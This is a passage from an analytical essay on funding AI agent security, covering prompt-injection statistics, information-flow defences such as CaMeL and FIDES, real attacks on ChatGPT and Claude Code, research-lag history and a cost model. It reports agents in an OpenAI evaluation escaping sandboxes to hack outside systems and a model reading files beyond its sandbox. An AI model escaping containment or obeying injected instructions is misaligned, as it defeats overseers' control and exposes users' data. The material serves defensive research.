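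Even a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat compared results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

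Still, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% in one generation is the best evidence for building and testing first. Developers made this progress even though nobody has a theory of why a model obeys one injected sentence and ignores another. Nasr and colleagues tested defences on models that are now more than a year old, so their figures probably overstate how easily an attacker would succeed against Opus 5. But those figures are still a good reason to distrust any rate from a fixed list of attacks.

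### Why a 1% success rate can still be too high

Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries, and the attacker can send the same assistant as many emails as they like. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of an attacker's emails has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If developers cut the chance per email to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 emails for the same odds, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

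Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Opus 4.6 show. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives the attacker a 98% chance of success within 20 tries. In the test, the success rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Apparently, attacks almost always failed in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. An average rate therefore overstates the risk for some users and understates it for others, and users can't easily tell which group they are in.

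An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims, and then it hardly matters whether the attempts are independent. If attackers beat Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, the average chance per attempt is at least 2.0% divided by 15, or about 0.13%. One email to each of 100,000 assistants would then hijack around 130 of them, if the attack was as good as those in the benchmark. A provider that watches for such campaigns might block the attack after the first few victims.

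Whether 130 hijacked assistants are a disaster depends on what they can do. Banks tolerate a steady rate of card fraud because they can cap losses and reverse many payments. In the earlier formula for yearly harm, N × p × d, training lowers p, the rate of incidents, while limits on an agent's powers lower d, the damage per incident. An engineer can usually check a limit, but p can jump from 2% to 96% when a cleverer attacker arrives.

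### Labels that follow the data

The best-developed limits on agents come from information-flow control, in which software labels every piece of data and checks the labels before the agent acts. Two systems from 2025 work this way.

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. One model is given the user's request, but not the contents of any email, and writes a short program that finds the accountant's latest message, extracts the deadline and puts it in the calendar. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and supplies the deadline. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and several American universities, describes the third part as an interpreter that runs the program and enforces the security policy. An injection in the message can make the deadline wrong, but it can't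 add a step that sends out the tax papers.

FIDES, from Microsoft, leaves more of the decisions to the model as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. For the attack on the tax documents, the labels might look like this:

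| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The attacker's email | No | Anyone |
| The tax documents | Yes | The user and the accountant |
| All three together | No | The user and the accountant |

The last row follows from two rules. A combination is trusted only if every part is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the combination. In symbols, readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

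When the model tries to send an email, ordinary code checks the labels first. The user's policy might allow the email only if the model has read nothing untrusted and the recipient is on the list of readers. The attacker's request fails both tests. The code never reads the attacker's sentence, so persuasive wording makes no difference.

However, a strict version of this policy would make the assistant nearly useless. Once it opened one message from a stranger, everything in the model's input would count as untrusted, and the assistant couldn't send anything for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. The software stores the email in a variable, and the model can use the variable's name to move the email to a folder without the text entering the model's input.

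Sometimes the model needs information from an email. FIDES can then pass the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a date or "yes" or "no". A date has no room for a hidden instruction, so a policy can treat it as safer than free text. An attacker may still cause the second model to return a false date.

### What FIDES guarantees

The guarantee is that no action goes ahead unless it satisfies the policy, whatever the model proposes. This holds only if the user's messages, the agent's configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the labels are right, and the checking code has no serious bugs. The policy also has to forbid the right things, because enforcing a policy that lets the assistant send anything to anyone would protect nobody.

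Costa and colleagues also worked out which security properties this kind of tracking can enforce. Tracking can stop an agent from passing on confidential data directly, but it doesn't stop every indirect leak. For example, if an assistant declines a meeting because of a secret appointment, the other party learns that the user is busy. Costa and colleagues judge this guarantee sufficient to stop most practical injection attacks.

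The case of the accountant's agent is harder. The accountant is on the list of readers, so the confidentiality label allows the assistant to send the tax papers. If the policy treats every outside message as untrusted, the integrity label stops the transfer, but the user then has to approve every exchange with the accounting firm, which removes much of the benefit of using an assistant. If the policy treats the firm's messages as trusted, the theft succeeds. The client's labels can't show that the firm's agent had just read a malicious message unless both organisations use the same labelling scheme and trust each other's labels.

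### What it costs in completed tasks

FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo test suite when its policy checks were on. Without them, practical attacks got through every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including their own, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

These attacks were fixed, and fixed attacks had made other defences look far better than they were. But knowing how FIDES works helps an attacker less than knowing how those defences work. More convincing text doesn't help, because the checking code ignores it. The attacker has to find a bug, a wrong label or a harmful action that the policy allows. Real systems certainly have such gaps, but engineers can look for them one by one and close them.

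The effect of FIDES on task completion depends on the comparison. With its policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent design when both used GPT-4o. The gain rose to 16% with o1, a model trained to reason at length, and came close to what a human making the best choices could achieve. Hiding untrusted text helps because the policies then permit more actions. With the policy checks off, the additional machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. That loss is small for a bank but perhaps annoying for a private user who has never had an incident.

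Some tasks are much more expensive to protect than others. Costa and colleagues make this exact by calling a task data independent if one fixed series of actions solves it regardless of what the mailbox contains. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the stored data are d, the condition is that

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

taken over all possible d. "Forward the newest email from my accountant to my wife" meets this condition, because the assistant doesn't have to read the email. "Do the tasks on my to-do list that are due today" doesn't, because the list decides what happens next. An agent that never looks inside its envelopes can do only the first type of task. Many people want an agent precisely for the second type, and here somebody has to decide how much authority a piece of text should have.

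Aashish Kolluri and other members of the FIDES team tried to make the system less intrusive with a successor, published in 2026, that plans ahead to avoid untrusted data where possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the successor needs fewer user approvals and completes at least as many tasks.

Some products use simpler measures related to these ideas. Anthropic's Claude Code combines permission rules with an optional sandbox and a model that assesses the agent's actions. A rule that forbids a command is easy to write and check, but it applies regardless of where the data in the command came from. The assessing model can take more context into account, but it's also a language model, so attackers may be able to fool it too. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests, which is also simple because it needs no labels.

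### Eleven attacks that broke old rules

Both sides can find support in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which appeared in May 2026 and argues for system-level defences. The paper sets out five principles from computer security. Least privilege is one of them, and the others are:

- Tamper resistance: attackers can't change the trusted parts of the system, such as the policy and the code that enforces it.
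- Complete mediation: the system checks every request, with no way around the check.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data doesn't reach places where it shouldn't go.
- The human weak link: the design allows for users who approve the wrong thing and administrators who make mistakes.

It then applies them to eleven real attacks on products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. By the paper's count, all eleven attacks violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, three violated complete mediation, two violated tamper resistance, and two exploited the human weak link. The count is a little low, because the paper's descriptions of some attacks include further violations, such as a violation of least privilege in an attack on ChatGPT's memory.

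That attack used an injection to plant instructions in the feature that stores a user's preferences. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker. ChatGPT should not have let outside text into a store it treated as trusted, and it had no need to contact arbitrary servers. In the attack on Claude Code, the product already asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted one common network command. An engineer could fix that mistake in an afternoon, although finding it is harder.

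For supporters of tools, this is nearly a complete argument. Product teams broke rules that security engineers have taught for decades, and following those rules could have prevented the damage without any new theory. Pirch and colleagues' finding that popular agents leave familiar security mechanisms unused supports the same argument.

The argument is weaker than the score of eleven out of eleven suggests. The authors chose the attacks, and almost any theft of data violates secure information flow by definition, so a perfect score on that principle was nearly certain. It is also easier to identify which principle an attack violated than to work out how to follow it. For several of the attacks, the paper proposes a defence but says it would be incomplete, make the agent less useful or ask too much of the user. For Copilot, for instance, nobody can list every safe web address in advance.

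### Can limits hold a capable agent?

Another objection is that sufficiently capable models will escape from any system built to contain them. The position paper responds with an incident at OpenAI, in which agents were being evaluated internally with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without general internet access, but shared a service for downloading software packages. With no outside attacker directing them, they used this service to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

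The authors argue that the containment failed because it was badly built. The package service could make requests that nobody checked, and its storage let supposedly isolated agents share messages. This explains convincingly what went wrong, but it's less reassuring about the future. Engineers can explain most escapes afterwards and improve the sandbox each time, but a more capable agent will look for gaps faster than its predecessor did. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident low in severity.

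A security team can keep tightening the limits without weakening earlier protections, as long as the enforcing code works correctly. If an engineer removes an action from the permitted list and changes nothing else, everything that was forbidden before is still forbidden. Retraining, by contrast, can make a model worse in unexpected ways. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-instant scored lower on a jailbreak test than the previous version. Grading errors explained some of the drop, but the rest seemed to be a real decline for some kinds of request.

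### The research that remains

Research funders can turn to the same paper's list of open problems, which starts with separating instructions from data. Pant and colleagues' theorem rules out a perfect guarantee in models of the usual design, and the position paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past attempts to do this at the model level. It is also unclear how to define the separation. A rule that an agent must ignore every instruction in outside text is too strict, because an agent learning to use a new program has to follow the manual. Even perfect separation wouldn't protect an agent from a false account number that an attacker put in an invoice, because the number is data and the agent would use it as such.

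Another problem is turning a user's wishes into a policy that software can enforce. Developers often ask a language model to write the policy, but have no reliable way to check that it wrote the right one. The paper suggests that the formal policy should allow exactly the actions that the user's instructions allow, in every situation the agent could reach. If the user says, "Don't share anything sensitive," somebody has to decide whether a tax return is sensitive when the recipient is the accountant, or the accountant's software. Natural language is ambiguous in such cases, so no automatic check can be certain. The research goal is to make the check reliable for restricted kinds of policy, and to limit how much the policy can differ from what the user meant.

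The remaining problem is that labels accumulate. When a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, current systems have to assume that all ten influenced it. Eventually every piece of data carries every restriction, and the labels stop being useful. Researchers could estimate how much information from each source ended up in the output, or remove a document, run the model again and see whether its action changes. A more ambitious approach is to trace the influence through the model's internal workings. If any of these worked, an assistant could read a stranger's email and still answer the user's boss afterwards without asking for permission.

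### New theory or existing theory

For attacks on a single agent, this evidence mostly supports applying existing theory. FIDES labels data using a mathematical scheme from 1976, and most of its new ideas adapt that scheme to a language model. There is still no theory of language models, so a funder who insisted on having one first could not yet have funded such a system. Developers who relied on training and filters, without any security theory, built many defences that failed.

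Defences still need research as well as engineering. How to check a policy against a user's words and how to keep labels from piling up are both research problems with an immediate use. They are likely to go underfunded, because a company's product team may find them too uncertain and a theorist may find them too messy. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme covers the first problem, but ARIA expects it to concentrate on other work. A funder looking for a neglected topic could start with these problems.

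New theory would be most valuable where existing theory has no obvious starting point. Information-flow control assumes that some authority sets the policy and that everyone accepts the labels. The client's assistant and the accounting firm's agent have no such authority over them both, and each side has reasons not to reveal where its data came from. The case for putting theory first is much stronger here, because today's tools were designed for a different situation.

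A theory that put an upper limit on a model's error rate, even one above zero, would also be very valuable. If a developer could prove that no attacker with a given budget succeeds more than once in a million attempts, companies could insure against the remaining losses and let agents do far more. But nobody is close to such a proof for a large language model, and measured error rates are falling without one. A funder might reasonably pay a few people to work on the theory and many more to make labels and policies practical.

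This division of the money depends on whether agents remain useful under such limits. If researchers can't solve the problem of accumulating labels, companies will probably turn off the checks for the tasks that matter most to them, as developers have already done with sandboxes. Security would then depend on the model's own resistance again, and work on a better theory of that resistance would deserve a much larger share of the money.

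## How long does research take to become usable?

Agent security is too young for anyone to have properly measured how long its research takes to become usable, but people have measured this in other fields. In the 1960s and 1970s, three American studies traced working technology back to the research behind it. They came to very different conclusions, partly because they looked back over different periods. There are more recent cases in computer security, including one where more than a decade of work has produced few reliable defences.

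### Twenty weapons and 710 events

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology. In 1965 it set up Project Hindsight to find out which kinds of research had actually improved its weapons. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, two torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), describes how they worked:

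1. They compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job.
2. They listed the science and technology in the new system that the older one lacked.
3. They traced each item back to "events". An event was a new idea together with the work that first tested it.
4. For each event they recorded who did the work, who paid for it and what the researchers were trying to achieve.

The teams found 710 events, probably a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. In a 1967 article in *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were scientific research done with no use in mind.

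Basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon under development when it addressed an assigned problem, and sometimes 20 years or more when it didn't. The final report suggests that a specific goal may shorten that time. It also found that ideas moved from scientists to engineers largely through personal contact.

Much of the useful work happened after development of the weapon had started, including about 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile and 41% of those behind the Lance missile. In at least three cases, officials had been wrongly assured that all the necessary knowledge was already available. This is good evidence for building tools first, since the engineers discovered what they didn't know by trying to build something.

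However, the teams counted only research done after the Second World War, so quantum mechanics and Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism could not appear among the 710 events. They also gave every event the same weight, although the transistor mattered more than most of the others put together. The final report says that people could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, and it warns readers not to treat the results as an argument against basic science.

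### The reply from the science funders

The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, paid for its own study, IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It followed five civilian innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory method for trapping unstable molecules).

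TRACES had no 1945 cutoff, and some of its events date from the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, is busiest in the 1930s, and ends when computer makers began using them in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, meaning work that sought knowledge without special regard for its use. This research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

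A rough calculation suggests that the time window accounts for part of the disagreement between TRACES and Hindsight. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission research, 20 were research for a particular application, and 10 were development. About 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the application research happened more than 20 years before the innovation. If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, as Hindsight roughly did, it would have kept about 21 non-mission events, 12 of application research and at most 10 of development. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about half.

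Half is still far more than 0.3%, so other choices must have mattered too. Hindsight studied upgrades of existing weapons, which need less new science than a new kind of microscope. It kept counting while engineers developed each weapon, whereas TRACES stopped at the point of innovation, before most of the later engineering. Each TRACES team also classified its own events under fairly loose definitions. The results also suited each study's sponsor. Hindsight found that defence money had supported 95% of the knowledge used in the Defense Department's weapons, and TRACES found that all five innovations originated in the kind of research the National Science Foundation funds.

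Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, tried again in 1976. With the help of specialists, they chose ten major advances in the treatment of heart and lung disease, then identified 529 key articles that had made those advances possible. Of these articles, 41% originally had no clinical aim, and 62% reported basic research. The 62% figure depends heavily on how they defined basic research, because they included any study of the mechanism behind an effect, even if the subjects were patients. Much of this research had both a practical aim and a scientific one, like Pasteur's.

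| Study | What it traced | How far back it looked | Share of basic research, by its own definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | To 1945 | 0.3% of events |
| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | To the 1850s | About 70% of events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 62% of key articles |

Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's medical study for the intensive care of newborn babies. By then people had often cited that study to support larger budgets for basic medical research. Grant and colleagues concluded that the original method, as published, was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Using a different method, based on databases of scientific articles, they found that between 2% and 21% of the research behind five advances was basic, and that the lag was about 17 years. They also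 cautioned against making too much of these figures.

In these studies, research aimed at a known problem reached weapons in roughly a decade, while research without one often took two or three decades. Most work on agent security is aimed at a known problem, so about nine years is probably the better starting guess. The studies don't settle what share of the money should go to basic research, because the answer changes with the time window and the definition used.

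But all of the studies started with things that worked and traced them back to the research behind them. They left out research that led nowhere, so they can show how long successful projects took but not how likely a new project is to succeed.

### Three theories that reached products

Information-flow control has the longest history of the cases in computer security. Dorothy Denning's theory, published in May 1976, arranges security labels in a lattice, where any two labels have a single least restrictive label at least as strict as both. By 1989 the programming language Perl could mark outside data as tainted. In 1999 Andrew Myers published a version of Java that checked labels, and in 2010 researchers tracked private data through Android phones. Few programmers adopted full label systems, which took a lot of work and blocked too many harmless actions.

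AI agents later created a problem that suited the theory. CaMeL and FIDES, which use labels to limit what a hijacked agent can do, both appeared in 2025, 49 years after Denning's 1976 paper. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) cites Denning's paper and her 1982 textbook.

On 20 May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as part of its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) calls it experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats that output as trusted and public, which is an insecure default. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter one. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, though it enforces policies for only some tools.

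The lag was 50 years counting from Denning, under four counting from 2022, when prompt injection got its name, and one counting from the paper by Costa and colleagues. For a funder today, the shorter figures are more relevant to work that adapts an existing theory, while the longest shows how long a theory can go unused when it doesn't yet have a suitable problem. The last step probably took only a year because the researchers work at the company that makes the product. One of them, Shruti Tople, co-wrote the announcement. This fits Hindsight's finding about personal contact, and a university team without such contacts should expect to wait longer.

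Differential privacy had a more direct path. It addresses a problem that statistical agencies have long faced, which is how to publish facts about a population without revealing facts about a person. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct most of it. Three years later Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition of privacy that takes this limit into account. A program M that answers questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible answers,

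P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an observer learns very little about whether a particular person is in the dataset. Programs achieve this by adding a measured amount of random noise to their answers.

Differential privacy was defined in 2006. The US Census Bureau used a variant for an online map of commuting patterns in 2008. Google began to collect some Chrome statistics this way in 2014, and Apple followed on the iPhone in 2016. The Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census and published the first detailed results in August 2021. The lag was two years for one specialised product, eight for the first very large one, and fifteen for a national census. The history also supports ARIA's argument about impossibility results, since Dinur and Nissim proved that protecting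 privacy meant giving up some accuracy, and a usable definition followed quickly.

The third case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code exactly meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Researchers had been trying to verify kernels since the 1970s. In 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its commercial attempt to build a highly secure system after almost a decade of work.

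In 2017, eight years after the seL4 proof, Boeing flew an unmanned helicopter that used the kernel while testers attacked it through its camera software and an infected USB stick. The attackers got into some of its systems but could not disturb the flight. The kernel has since found users in defence and other specialised fields, but ordinary phones and laptops still run on much larger kernels without such a proof.

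| Idea | Key publication | First notable use | Large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow control for agents | 1976 (theory), 2025 (agents) | 2026, as an experimental feature | Not yet |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008, a census map | 2014 to 2021 |
| Verified seL4 kernel | 2009 | By 2017, a test helicopter | Limited to specialised systems |

These are famous successes, so they have the same bias as Hindsight and TRACES. In each case, the researchers could state exactly what they wanted to guarantee and then prove it for every attack that the definition covered. Funders can check in advance whether a project has these features.

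### The record on adversarial examples

In 2013 researchers showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In the basic research problem, the attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, and wins if the classifier gives the wrong answer.

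Thousands of papers followed. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year they and Anish Athalye examined nine new defences from a single conference, breaking six completely and one in part. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others got past 13 more. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences for language models.

The training method that did help has improved slowly. The best models got about 45% of altered pictures right in 2017 and about 74% in 2024, on a standard set of small photographs with changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary models get well over 90% of unaltered pictures right. Seven years of work by a large field therefore produced a real gain on a simplified problem, but did not produce anything reliable enough for a bank to use.

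Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, with Carlini and Tramèr among them, argue that the move to language models has made things worse. They warn that another decade of work may not bring meaningful progress, for three reasons:

- The problems are harder to define. A wrong label on a picture is a clear failure, but people disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. Researchers also have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit, since an attacker can write any text at all.
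- They are harder to solve. Researchers could find strong attacks on images automatically by following the model's own error signal. Text comes in separate tokens, so this works badly, and people still found better attacks than programs did. Developers then can't easily train against the worst case.
- They are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge makes mistakes or falls for attacks itself. Companies also update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat.

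Prompt injection is a slightly better case than most because its goal is often clear. For example, an agent either sends the email or doesn't. But the attacker can still write anything, and realistic test environments are expensive to build.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that slow progress is to be expected because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that companies don't need a perfect model if the software around it makes failures rare. They accept that such software protects users but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They also consider the objection that newer models are harder to attack, and reply that average resistance has improved while resistance to the strongest attacks has barely changed.

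Claude Opus 5's results on prompt injection make the last reply look weaker at the end of 2026 than when it was written, although those results were still measured against particular attackers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025, and finds that most defences still have no provable guarantee.

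Other researchers support the complaint about methods. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined all 72 papers centred on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine common flaws in its main contribution. A flaw doesn't make a result false, but it can make the result hard to build on. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) identified similar problems at about the same time as Rando and colleagues. It recommends shared leaderboards and tests on open models.

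Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are exposing a real danger or trying to advance scientific understanding. For work of the second kind, they recommend small, exactly defined problems, since a field that can't solve those is unlikely to solve vague ones. A funder could similarly ask what exactly a proposed project on agent security would prove or measure, and how anyone would know if it had failed.

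### A simple timing model

The model below compares a tool with a research project that costs the same. All of its numbers are invented, and it is meant to show which of them matter most.

Suppose that attacks on agents cause the same losses every year, and count one year's losses as 1. The tool is ready at once and removes 20% of the losses for two years, after which attackers have learned to get around it. The research project has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it removes 80% of the losses every year from the end of year two onward. Over H years, with a research lag of L years,

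value of the tool = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

expected value of the research = 0.2 × 0.8 × (H − L) = 0.16 × (H − L)

The research and the tool are worth the same when H = L + 0.4/0.16, or L + 2.5. With a two-year lag, the research is worth more only if the funder counts benefits over more than 4.5 years. With a one-year lag, that threshold falls to 3.5 years. Over ten years, the research in the original example is worth 1.28, more than three times as much as the tool.

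The histories above suggest some more realistic lags:

| Lag | Where it comes from | Research wins if benefits count for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | FIDES, from paper to experimental release | 3.5 years |
| 2 years | The original example | 4.5 years |
| 8 years | Differential privacy to Chrome; seL4 to the helicopter test | 10.5 years |
| 9 years | Basic research on an assigned problem, in Hindsight | 11.5 years |
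| 20 years | Some of Hindsight's undirected research | 22.5 years |

If results are wanted within about four years, research that adapts an existing theory to agents can compete with work on tools. Developing an entirely new theory probably requires a funder who can wait more than ten years. If AI systems take over much of the research, these delays could become much shorter, though the time it takes to adopt results may shrink less than the time it takes to prove them.

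The chance of success matters at least as much as the lag. If the chance is 5% instead of 20%, the research in the original example is worth only 0.04 a year and takes 12 years to overtake the tool. The record on adversarial examples suggests that even 5% may be too high for a project to make language models resist every injection. Raising the chance from 20% to 40% brings the break-even point down from 4.5 years to 3.25, which is slightly better than halving the lag. So a funder should spend time choosing projects with exact, achievable goals, as well as getting them started early.

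Growth in the use of agents favors research over the tool. Suppose losses double every year, from 1 to 2 to 4. The tool then saves 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6. The research saves 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 in the third year alone, so it overtakes the tool just before that year ends. But a research result can go out of date. If developers switch to a new kind of agent and the result stops working after two years, it is worth 0.32 in the original example and never catches up.

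A budget usually covers several projects, and their benefits overlap. If each project has an independent 20% chance of removing the same 80% of losses, each additional project is worth 0.8 times as much as the one before, because an earlier project may already have removed those losses. Over ten years, the first project is worth 1.28, the sixth about 0.42 and the seventh about 0.34. Even a patient funder would therefore choose a tool worth 0.4 over a seventh project.

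### What the model leaves out

If an engineer can update the tool every two years at a tenth of the original cost, it keeps saving 0.2 a year, and the research, which saves 0.16 a year, never overtakes it. If each renewal costs as much as the first version, five versions over ten years save 2.0 in total, or 0.4 for each payment, and research is again the better use of the money. Records of what it costs to maintain today's defences would help funders greatly.

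Tools can also improve the research that follows. Suppose researchers who first watch the tool in use for a year have a 30% chance of success instead of 20%, but finish a year later. Their project is worth 0.24 × (H − 3), while a project started immediately is worth 0.16 × (H − 2). The delayed project is worth more on any horizon longer than five years, even without counting what the tool saves. The late events in the Minuteman and Lance programmes make an effect like this plausible, but its size is unknown. The effect would probably be small for networks of agents from different companies, because few such networks exist to watch.

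The model also gives equal weight to losses in year one and year eight, but some early damage can't be undone. Leaked medical records can't be made private again, and later research can't help a company that an attack has already bankrupted. Irreversible harm is a strong reason to buy tools for the agents that already handle money and private data. If the worst harm would come from large networks that companies haven't built yet, the same reasoning favours starting research now, because a tool that lasts two years would be obsolete before it was needed.

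Finally, some early design choices last for years. If companies settle on a protocol in year three, a result from year two can shape everything they build on it, while a result from year four may have to wait for the next protocol. A one-year lag could then do far more harm than the model suggests. Tools can also make such choices hard to change. Microsoft plans to propose adding security labels to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. If the proposal succeeds, its default for unlabelled data could stay in use for many years, so a few months of research on that default now may do more good than a much larger project later.

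## Who would pay for each kind of work anyway?

A grant changes little if it pays for work that somebody else was about to fund. So even a funder who knew how useful a project would be, and how soon, would still have to ask who else might pay for it. Several practical things that agents badly need have no buyer, and the same is true of some theory. People who favour theory often argue that companies need tools and will buy them, which leaves theory to governments and charities, but this is right about only some tools and some theory.

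### Knowledge that a company can't keep

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, made the standard argument that companies do less research than would be best for everyone. A company that pays for research bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use the published result for free. If the company keeps the result secret, most people who could have used it go without. Companies underinvest most in basic research, because its uses are hard to predict and often turn up in another company's business.

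Let B be what a result is worth to everyone together, C what it costs, and s the share of the benefit that the company paying for it can keep. Then

the work is worth doing if B > C

the company will pay for it if s × B > C

Suppose a better way of labelling data costs $5 million to develop and is worth $50 million to all agent developers combined. A developer that gets 8% of that benefit gains $4 million, so it waits for someone else to do the work. A developer that gets 30% gains $15 million and might well pay for all of it. By this argument, we should expect companies to fund too little research, but still some. The argument is weaker in an industry with a few very large companies, and it hardly applies to a monitor sold as a service, because customers who don't pay can't use it.

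The June 2026 call on networks of agents uses this argument to select projects. Under the heading "philanthropic fit", Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem. They don't define the three failures, but Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gives examples that roughly match them:

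- Market failure: understanding why models develop unexpected abilities takes expensive basic research that brings in little money soon.
- Coordination failure: protecting AI infrastructure against hostile states takes years, and companies may not organise the work together without a clear sign of demand.
- Incentive failure: when harm arises from many agents interacting, it may be unclear who is liable, so nobody has a strong reason to prevent it.

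The theft through the accountant's agent is an example of the last problem. The accounting firm can blame the client, whose assistant sent the papers; the client can blame the firm, whose agent asked for them; and both can blame the companies that made the agents.

The test is sensible but hard to apply. Nobody can observe what companies would have done without the grant, and applicants have an incentive to say that no company would take on their project. The call also normally leaves patents and other intellectual property with the grantee, so a university could get funding by arguing that nobody could sell a result, then charge for it. ARIA avoids this for software by requiring its teams to make their code open source.

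### Who is spending money now

Investors are putting a lot of money into companies that protect agents. Four of these companies raised $314 million in about 100 days. Straiker raised $64 million in June (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*), and Zenity raised $125 million in August (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*). HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September and will spend part of it on protecting coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Rein Security raised $25 million in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*).

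Public budgets are much smaller. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, tests advanced models. Its 2026 appropriation is $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to a letter from members of Congress posted online by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the government's request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut overall funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million.

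The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first £27 million of grants in February 2026. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) surveys commitments from charities, including a $100 million pledge from the American Hewlett Foundation.

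The laboratories' own spending is the largest gap in these figures. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests heavily in safety research but gives no amount.

| Who pays | Amount | Period | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in four security companies (Dina, Arghire, Wheatley) | $314 million | 100 days in 2026 | Also pays for sales and growth, probably over several years |
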